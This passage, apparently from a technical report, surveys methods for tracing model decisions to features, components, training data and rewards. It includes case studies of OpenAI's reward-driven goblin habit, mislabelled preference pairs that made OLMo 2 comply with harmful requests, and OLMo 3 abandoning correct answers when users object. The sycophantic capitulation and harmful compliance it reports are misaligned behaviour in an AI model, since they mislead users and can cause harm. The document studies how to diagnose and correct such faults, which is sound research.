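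Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the decision. By that standard, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. This matters most to a claimant or outside auditor who receives one explanation and can't see the model. An investigator with access can rerun the model instead, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate that, if the model's output can't change too steeply, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a small change to any of 10 variables matters, without false alarms. A scoring model can usually do that many runs quickly.

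Another way to test attributions is to plant a fault and see whether they reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using networks that told birds from dogs. In one test they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and the network learned to recognise the background. The attributions highlighted the background, scoring 0.78 to 0.98 for similarity to a reference picture (1 means identical), although the researchers built the reference partly from each method's own output. In another test they gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. The attributions for those pictures looked much the same as with correct labels (similarity of 0.73 to 0.99), so they offered little help in finding the fault.

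The researchers also asked 54 people to decide whether models were fit to sell. Participants doubted the model that relied on backgrounds, but some still recommended it. They firmly rejected the one with wrong labels, mostly because they could see its wrong predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later found, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), that the methods they tested were ineffective when the user didn't know which misleading signal to look for. Attributions sometimes pointed to a signal that the model didn't use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some methods. All this evidence comes from planted faults, mostly in images. A table with a dozen named columns should be easier to search, but even there an investigator would do well to treat an attribution as a lead and check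 it by changing the input.

### Why a large contribution does not prove a fault

Even a perfectly accurate attribution describes only what the model did, not whether it should have done it. In the pneumonia project, anyone could read the weight for asthma in the logistic regression, but recognizing that the weight was dangerous took medical knowledge.

Changes of address could be fair to consider if people who move often make more false claims, but they could also stand in for a protected trait. Suppose honest claimants from an ethnic minority have moved three times on average and other honest claimants 1.5 times, perhaps because landlords treat them differently. The model then gives honest claimants from the minority 1.5 points more on average, although ethnicity is not among its inputs. The attribution doesn't show this, because anyone with three moves gets a contribution of 1 × (3 − 2)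 = 1, whichever group they belong to.

The agency needs outcomes as well as scores to tell the two situations apart. It can check whether moving predicts fraud within each group, and how many honest claimants in each group the model flags. Someone also has to decide whether the variable is an acceptable reason for treating people differently. A small contribution from one variable doesn't rule out a stand-in for group membership, because the same information may be spread over several variables. Caraker and colleagues argue that audits which use Shapley values to look for stand-ins are unreliable when inputs overlap, since the credit can move from one variable to another. Comparing error rates between groups avoids that problem, but the agency must know which group people belong to.

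### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, expressing doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model. A readable model would avoid much of the trouble with attribution, though how much accuracy it gives up varies by dataset.

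Readable models are often almost as accurate as less readable ones. The pneumonia model with separate risk curves was about as accurate as the neural network. *XNNTab* (2025) compares boosted trees with logistic regression and single decision trees on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases. The better of the two simple models scored within about 0.04 of boosted trees on five datasets, but about 0.10 lower on the sixth and 0.19 lower on the seventh (0.448 against 0.638). The paper's own readable neural network scored 0.634 on the seventh, though its developers had an interest in a good result. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* explains that models that add up separate curves lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables in combination.

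Rudin's advice therefore seems right as a starting point for decisions based on tabular data, but this evidence isn't enough to support the stronger claim. An agency can have both kinds of model built and compare their accuracy on the same past cases. If they perform about equally well, the agency has little reason to accept a model that nobody can read. If the readable model is much less accurate, it will wrongly flag or miss more people, and the agency has to weigh that against being able to find and correct the model's errors.

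It also has to check that officials can read the model. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that some models presented as readable have curves so irregular that nobody can compare them with what experts know. His alternative restricts the effect of each pair of variables to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard models with one curve per variable and nearly as accurate as those that also allow pairs.

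## Finding which internal components drove the decision

Some decisions depend on material that doesn't fit in a table, such as letters or case files. An agency that wants software to read them will probably use a large language model. Knowing which words influenced the model's output doesn't tell engineers what to change inside the network. To find that out, they alter part of the network, such as a whole layer, a single neuron or an internal feature, and see how the output changes.

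Researchers have tried these methods mostly on image classifiers and language models, many of them far smaller than those in commercial use. An agency that uses logistic regression or boosted trees needs these methods less, because it can print every part of its model.

### Removing one component

The crudest method is ablation. The engineer sets a component's output to zero, runs the case again and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the component contributed to the original decision.

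But later layers still receive the zero as input. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that ablation doesn't really remove a component, because it pushes the network into states it doesn't normally enter. Suppose a neuron outputs about 2.5 for every case file. Later layers have adjusted to that value in training, so replacing it with zero could disrupt every decision, even though the neuron carries no information about any claimant. To avoid this, the engineer can use the neuron's average value (mean ablation) or its value from another file (resampling).

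The choice of replacement values for neurons can reverse the conclusion. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a language model with 600 million weights ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons per question that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons passed the usual check. But when Yavuz gave them the values they had taken on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about a specific capital, such as Paris. An engineer who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model looks up capitals in these neurons.

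### Copying activations from a correct run

Activation patching replaces a component's activations in one run of the model with those from another. It works best with two inputs that differ in one relevant respect, when the model gets only one of them right. The engineer runs the model on both, copies one component's activations from the correct run into the faulty one, and recomputes the activations that depend on it.

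Suppose a language model reads claim files and recommends "pay" or "check". It wrongly recommends checking a woman whose file mentions a stay abroad, but it recommends paying when the same file mentions a stay in another town. The engineer subtracts the model's score for "check" from its score for "pay" and gets −2 in the faulty run and +3 in the correct one. Copying the activations of layer 12 from the correct run into the faulty run raises the difference to +2. *Test, then Route* (2026) defines a recovery score for this kind of result:

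R = (patched − faulty) ÷ (correct − faulty) = (2 − (−2)) ÷ (3 − (−2)) = 0.8

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the correct result. The engineer can repeat this for every layer to see where the difference between the two files begins to affect the recommendation. Some patches break the model, so the same paper counts a changed answer only if the two permitted answers still have a combined probability of at least 30%.

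The engineer can also copy in the other direction, from the faulty run into the correct one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, which shows what breaks the behaviour, and calls copying from the correct run into the faulty one denoising, which shows what restores it. The two can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce "pay", restoring one repairs the faulty run, but spoiling one leaves the correct run unharmed. If the model needs both, spoiling either one damages the correct run, but restoring only one doesn't repair the faulty run. An engineer who uses only one direction may therefore miss a component that matters.

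*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models with up to six billion weights, found that how researchers corrupt the input and measure the output can change which components look important. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching finds the places where a signal takes effect, including places that only route or combine it. Even with a well-chosen patch, the component that restores the right answer may be passing on what an earlier layer computed, so it isn't necessarily the best one to edit.

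Yavuz's second experiment shows how much a successful patch can establish. It follows a demonstration by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model with 32 billion weights, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar, the villain, to Simba, the hero. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions of this kind, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. To answer that question, a model has to identify Simba as the main character and then Scar as his father's killer. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the ones recorded when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?").

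In three models with one to two billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of the 32 cases where it had originally been right. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for the right answer. So part of the effect was disruption, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only Simba.

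### Removing many components at random

Testing components one at a time can miss those that have a backup. Suppose two parts of an image classifier do the same job. Removing both lowers the score for the right label by 10 points, but removing either one alone has no effect, so each appears useless.

Shah and colleagues deal with this by removing many components together. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), switches off a random subset, records how far the correct label's score is above the best wrong one, and repeats this many thousands of times for the same image. It then fits a linear regression:

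predicted result = constant + sum of the scores of the components left in place

Each component's score estimates how much it contributes to this one prediction. In the example, suppose each trial removes a random 5% of the components. When the first of the pair is missing, the second is missing too about 5% of the time, so each gets a score of about 0.5. The scores show that both have some effect, but they add up to 1, while the real loss from removing both is 10, because a sum of separate scores can't fully represent components that stand in for each other.

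The researchers tested COAR on a network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Its components were 22,720 filters, small units that each respond to some visual pattern. For each image, they made 100,000 runs with 5% of the filters switched off. They then used COAR's scores to predict the effect of switching off new random subsets. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real results, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The method also worked on two language models, but most of the evidence comes from images.

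The scores were good enough to correct individual mistakes. The network had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and switching off three filters corrected this without changing the average result on other images. The images whose results changed most tended to contain pen-like objects too. The researchers could correct every misclassified image in the validation set, one at a time, with a median drop in accuracy of no more than 0.2%. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so correcting one could mean getting about 100 others wrong.

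COAR did better against a fault with a wider effect. The researchers put a blue square in half of the aeroplane pictures used to train a smaller network, which learned to treat the square as a sign of an aeroplane. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers scored the filters on ten matching pairs of images, with and without the square, and switched off 25 of the 2,306. Accuracy on images with the square rose to 84%, and accuracy on images without it changed by no more than one percentage point. The researchers could make these pairs because they already knew about the square. An agency that doesn't know why its model is wrong has to identify a possible cause first.

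### Estimating the effect of two million features

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations in more readable parts. It approximates the activations at one layer as

constant + z(1) × d(1) + z(2) × d(2) + …

where each d is a fixed direction, or internal feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the text at hand. Training rewards the SAE for a close approximation and forces most of the strengths to be zero, so only a few features describe any one piece of text. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

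OpenAI typically uses sparse autoencoders with about two million features, which it calls latents. Removing them one by one would take about two million reruns for a single prompt, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) estimate the effect of each removal instead, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their estimate starts from the loss, which is low when the model gives a particular answer a high probability. If removing a feature would raise the loss, the feature was helping to produce that answer.

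Let a be the activations at one token of the prompt, ā their average over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. The product a·d measures how far the activations point in that direction. Mean ablation moves this value from a·d to ā·d, which is a change of

ā·d − a·d = −(a − ā)·d

Let g be the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each activation. The slope along the feature's direction is then g·d. Over a short distance, the change in the loss is roughly the slope times the distance moved:

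change in loss ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose g·d is −0.5, so the loss falls as the feature gets stronger, and (a − ā)·d is 2, so the feature is well above its average. Removing the feature should raise the loss by −(−0.5) × 2 = 1.0. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability, this would make the answer about 2.7 times less likely. The software needs to calculate g only once per answer, and can then estimate every feature's effect by multiplication.

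The second factor excludes features that could have produced the answer but didn't. A feature might have a steep slope of −5 but be no stronger than usual in this prompt. Its attribution is then zero, even though boosting it would make the answer much more likely. Because the aim is to find out what made the model write an answer, Dupre la Tour and Mossing also recommend using answers that the model wrote itself.

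The approximation fails if the slope changes between a·d and ā·d. Suppose the loss is 1 ÷ (1 + eˣ), an S-shaped curve where x is the feature's strength, and x is 6 in this case but 0 on average. The curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about −0.0025, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.015. The real rise is about 0.50, because the curve gets much steeper toward 0. Averaging the slope over several points along the path, as Integrated Gradients does, reduces this error but takes more computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists other known problems with such estimates, including effects that cancel out. The attention weights a language model assigns to words also cause a bias, because they must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the rest.

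Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faulty models. OpenAI had trained the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had also begun to behave badly on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each feature, they calculated the difference in attribution between the two answers and averaged it over the pairs. Taking the difference removes much of what the answers have in common, such as the topic. They kept the 100 features with the largest differences, many of which were linked to words like "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

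They then tested these features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. Suppressing many of the features made the faulty model behave better, and boosting them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse, as graded by GPT-5, another OpenAI model. More features on this list had such effects than on a list of the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models. These results matter because an estimate from slopes could easily have picked features that had no effect on behavior.

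The second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of answers, the method again found many features that could steer behaviour in both directions. The same feature topped both lists. It was active in heated political writing, and boosting it made the model's answers aggressive and extreme, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative". In both tests, it was also the feature that most worsened a well-behaved model, increasing misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

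These results describe a tendency across dozens of answers, so they don't establish that the provocative feature caused any particular one. An engineer investigating one wrong recommendation could run the model on the same file many times and sort the answers into good and bad, but only if the model sometimes gets the file right. If it always recommends checking the woman who went abroad, the engineer has to add other people's files, and averaging across them may hide whatever was specific to her case.

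### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to show the whole route from one prompt to one output. Researchers first replace some of the network's layers with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer does to its input. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, the graph's nodes are the words of the prompt, the features active at each layer and position, and the candidates for the next word. The arrows between them have weights, for which *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

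contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

If a feature for foreign addresses has an activation of 3 and its weight to a feature for absence from the country is 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to the second feature. A transcoder never reproduces its layer's output perfectly, so researchers add an error term for the difference, and any influence that passes through that term remains unexplained.

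Computers build these graphs quickly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds for a model with 600 million weights to a minute or two for one with 14 billion, with each graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features. Reading a graph takes longer, because someone has to remove the minor arrows, group related features and decide what each group does. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) shows that a language model can do some of this grouping. However, the test covered one model and a small set of tasks, and the method ignored where in the prompt and network each feature occurred.

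An engineer would want to use the arrows to predict what happens when a feature is switched off. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested this with pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers and found a serious source of error. Many SAEs score every feature and keep only a fixed number with the highest scores. Suppose an SAE keeps two features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Switching off a feature in the previous layer raises the third score to 3.1 and leaves the others unchanged. The third feature is now selected in place of the second, whose value drops from 3.0 to zero. The standard graph includes only the features that were selected at the start, so it predicts no change.

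Li tested five public pairs of this kind and found that switching off one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Li's corrected version adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selects again. On the main pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction of the new feature strengths and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

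Li then put the predicted strengths back into the network and tested how well they predicted its output on a subject-verb agreement task. The corrected graph had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. It did worse than predicting no change, which would have given an error of 0.237. When one feature replaces another in the SAE's description, the description can change more than the network's activations do. In the real network, a change in the SAE's approximation error cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. The corrected graph was better at predicting the SAE's next description, but what matters for a wrong decision is predicting what the network would do, and the corrected graph was worse at that.

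The networks in this study had only 70 or 160 million weights, and the output test used one pair of SAEs and one grammar task. The errors could be larger or smaller in a commercial model, and they also depend on the type of SAE. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 with an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score. An engineer who has a particular feature in mind can simply switch it off and run the network again. For the 48 interventions that Li timed on a graphics chip, exact reruns took 2.93 milliseconds and the corrected graph took 10.3.

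### Different features from the same network

A feature that appears in one SAE may be missing from another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same network and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. For a smaller SAE on a much smaller model, the figure was 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the smaller model, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If an engineer looks for a suspicious feature and doesn't find it, an SAE trained with a different seed might still contain it.

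The features that do reappear seem to matter more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features appeared in nearly all of them or almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments.

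As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's activations each time, so they weren't pure noise, but the SAEs divided that region differently. Anyone who traces a fault to a single feature can train a few more SAEs with other seeds and check that the feature, or at least the region, appears again. That may be harder with very large SAEs, since Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap shrinks as the number of features grows.

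### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with fixed components, more than one group of them may account for the same output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first or only the second input is 1. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used and where in the network it was carried out.

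The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could examine every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had more than 500 possible interpretations as a series of logical steps. All of them passed the standard tests, so the tests could not be used to choose among them.

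A tiny network trained on one task has a lot of spare capacity, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained such networks on several tasks at once. Large language models might therefore have less of this problem, but Yavuz found a version of it in the two-step questions. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. Far fewer than 12 neurons were usually enough to change the model's answer, and sometimes one was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, perhaps because the answer was then easier to change. However, Yavuz chose the cut-off between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

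### Is it enough that the intervention works?

One reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up a network's activations rather than a full list of the features the network uses. This is mostly convincing for an engineer who has to stop an error. If suppressing a feature prevents the wrong recommendations and leaves the right ones unchanged, it hardly matters that suppressing a different feature would have worked as well.

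However, the intervention has to work on more than the case that led to it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that many proposed features fail as debugging tools because changing them affects several behaviours at once or has different effects on similar inputs. They cite an SAE feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat conversations but which no longer worked on ordinary web text. In a more successful example, boosting features for a kind of text-search pattern made a model better at writing code that needed it. An engineer can't tell whether a new feature will work reliably without testing it on cases that weren't used to find it.

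The pragmatic reply is weaker when a claimant or a judge wants to know why the model decided against someone. Suppose an engineer finds a group of neurons that is active in the woman's file, and replacing its activations changes "check" to "pay". In the files the engineer has looked at, the group responds to people with foreign surnames, who are also the people with long stays abroad. The intervention works equally well whether the group represents surnames or stays abroad, but if it represents surnames, the model may be discriminating by origin. To find out which it represents, the engineer has to run files that have one trait without the other, such as those of people with foreign surnames who have never left the country.

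## Finding the training data or reward that caused the behaviour

Suppose the engineer runs those files and finds that the neurons do respond to foreign surnames. The model must have learned this in training, perhaps from old files in which officials checked people with foreign surnames more often. If the developer suppresses the neurons but keeps the same training files, the next version may learn the same response. The engineer needs to know which examples, or which part of the training procedure, produced it.

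### What would the model do without this example?

Tracing a behaviour to one training example means working out what the model would do if it had been trained without that example. The direct way is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the two versions. An agency can do this with a scoring model that trains in seconds. It is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train on millions of examples, because each example would need its own training run.

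Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the answer from a single trained model. Influence functions, which they adapted from statistics, rely on the fact that training ideally stops where the slopes of the loss on all the examples cancel out. Removing one example upsets that balance, and the formula estimates how much this would matter for a new case. If there are n examples and the investigator removes example z,

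change in loss on the new case ≈ (1 ÷ n) × g(new)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient for example z, which lists the slope of its loss with respect to each weight. It shows how strongly the example affected the weights during training, and in which direction. H, the Hessian, is a table of how each slope of the average training loss changes when each weight changes. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how the weights would move without the example. The movement is small where it would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by g(new) then converts the movement into a change in the loss on the new case. (The raised T means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up.) A negative result means the model would do better on the new case without the example.

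Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts the same overpayment for every claim. In 99 of its 100 training claims the overpayment was 10, and in the last a clerk typed 110 by mistake. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets w to the average, 11. For a new claim with a true overpayment of 5, g(new) is 11 − 5 = 6. For the mistyped claim, g(z) is 11 − 110 = −99, and H is 1. The formula gives

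(1 ÷ 100) × 6 × 1 × (−99) = −5.94

Retraining without the mistyped claim would lower w to 10 and reduce the loss on the new claim from 18 to 12.5, a change of −5.5. The estimate, which required no retraining, is close to this value.

Koh and Liang also checked influence estimates against actual retraining, using a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. They took one digit that the model had misclassified, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each image in turn. The estimated and actual changes matched closely.

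### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a logistic regression with 46 input variables, that is about 2,000 entries. For a language model with a billion weights it is 10¹⁸, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with something simpler. The crudest method leaves it out and measures only how similar the two gradients are. A better one, K-FAC, approximates the Hessian for each layer using two much smaller tables. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a refined version of K-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights, but those models had been through only their initial training on general text. The assistant whose answers the paper studied was larger and had been trained further, so the results don't explain why the assistant gave one answer rather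 than another.

The formula also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom, but neither is usually true of a neural network. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that in that case the formula approximates a different quantity, roughly the effect of changing one example's importance while keeping the model close to its present state. As with components, removing one example at a time can miss the effect of a group, such as 500 old files that all train the model to count foreign surnames against people.

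Researchers can test whether the top-ranked examples have anything to do with the behaviour. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed from a training set every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a "himself" or "herself" that refers back to the subject. They trained one model on the full set and another on what was left. For test sentences that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest.

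The results depended heavily on the property. In the largest grammar experiment, when the property was the use of words like "few" after "there are", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had it. For "himself" and "herself", at most 30% did, although an ordinary keyword search found those sentences perfectly. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, the best figure was 35%. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both.

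Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, probably helps a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The models were small and the researchers trained each only once, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. But an engineer who looks up which files were influential in the case of the woman who went abroad should expect some that merely mention the same town.

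Attribution can also start from internal features instead of the model's answers. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) fitted a simple formula that predicts from 75 SAE features whether a language model will refuse a request. The study then measured how one training step on each of 200 examples changed the formula. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the formula described the model weakly, and on three sets of prompts it was between 1.6 and 13.9 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

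### OpenAI's goblins

Some faults come from a reward rather than from the examples people collected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one such reward gave the models behind ChatGPT a habit of mentioning goblins. The habit was mostly harmless, but few developers have published such a detailed investigation of this kind.

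In November 2025, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins, after users complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was overfamiliar. Since the launch, the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Nobody was very worried until GPT-5.4 mentioned them even more. This time, OpenAI found that the mentions were mainly in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

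This didn't yet show that training was responsible, because the system prompt for Nerdy told the model to be playful, and that alone might have produced goblins. So OpenAI took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for a nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. Because the compared answers were to the same task, the difference can't be due to certain tasks attracting both goblins and high scores. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the percentage doesn't show how much higher their scores were.

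The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. This happened because the same weights produce both kinds of answers.

The habit then got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns that mentioning them is normal and does it more often, and its answers may in turn be used to train another model. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and a surprising number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

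This explains why removing the original cause did not fix GPT-5.5. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

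OpenAI's explanation is convincing because the usage figures, the reward scores and the training data all fit it. However, OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. The behaviour was also easy to measure, since anyone can count how often a model writes "goblin". It would be harder to measure whether a model is slightly too suspicious of people with foreign surnames, because no single word marks that behaviour.

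### Mislabelled examples in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did retrain their model, and they studied a more serious fault. They used OLMo 2, a language model whose developer, AllenAI, publishes its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of its training, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses preference pairs. Each pair has an "accepted" and a "rejected" answer to the same prompt, and DPO makes the model favour the accepted one. After this stage, OLMo 2 sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers collected 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts, and 7.63% of the answers were harmful. Before DPO, the rate had been close to zero.

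To find the source, they compared activations rather than gradients. They wrote 150 prompts that triggered the fault and ran a harmful and a harmless answer to each through the model as it was before DPO. For each prompt, they subtracted one answer's average activations from the other's, then averaged these differences to get a direction for the fault. They did the same subtraction for the accepted and rejected answers in all 378,341 training pairs. Each pair's score was the cosine of the angle between its difference and the fault direction, so a pair that pushed the model straight toward the fault would score 1.

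Many of the top-ranked pairs turned out to have the wrong labels. The prompt was a harmful request, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused. AllenAI had collected answers from 20 language models and let another model, GPT-4o, grade them, and some harmful answers had received the higher grade. Xiao and Aranguri then changed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the DPO stage:

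| Change to 30,000 pairs | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Switch the labels of random pairs | 4.96% |
| Switch the labels of the top-ranked pairs | 1.66% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced the fault by about 63%, while removing random pairs had little effect. This is good evidence that the top-ranked pairs were a cause. Switching their labels reduced the fault by 78%, but switching the labels of random pairs also reduced it by 35%, perhaps because this weakens everything the model learns from DPO. So only part of the 78% is due to the ranking. Switching labels also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by a few points, whether the pairs were top-ranked or random.

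An engineer might not need activations to find pairs like these. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, asking a language model to rate how toxic each answer was worked better than their own method (3.48% harmful answers afterwards, against 5.13%). Their method worked better with 30,000 pairs, and it was cheaper, at about $30 for the whole dataset compared with $500. A few of the 20 source models had supplied a disproportionate share of the bad answers, and removing everything from four of those models gave the researchers their best result, a harmful rate of 1.17%.

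### A diffuse cause in OLMo 3

The same method failed on a different fault in the next version of the model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 switches to a wrong answer after it answers a factual question correctly and the user objects, for example by saying "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

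The researchers looked for training examples that could have taught the model to give in, and found none. Only 4% of the data consisted of conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 examples, but the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them. The accepted answers did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). The researchers then ranked the pairs by Xiao and Aranguri's method and removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000, which had little effect on how often the model gave in.

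The ranking might have missed the right pairs, so this result alone doesn't prove that the cause was spread across the data. But the researchers also used another method to select the most sycophantic pairs. With OLMo 3's normal training settings, a model trained on the top 25,000 pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on a random 25,000, although the same method worked on an older dataset. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect. These results are hard to explain if a small group of bad examples was to blame.

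The cause seems to have been the choice of models that wrote the answers. For 125,000 of the pairs, AllenAI took the accepted answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. This is an easy way to get pairs in which one answer is usually better. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user who objected. DPO trains a model to favour whatever distinguishes the accepted answers from the rejected ones, apparently including traits that are not visible in any single pair. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the accepted ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

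They also trained the model on answers from 15 different pairs of models and compared its behaviour with

ln(rate at which the accepted model gives in ÷ rate at which the rejected model gives in)

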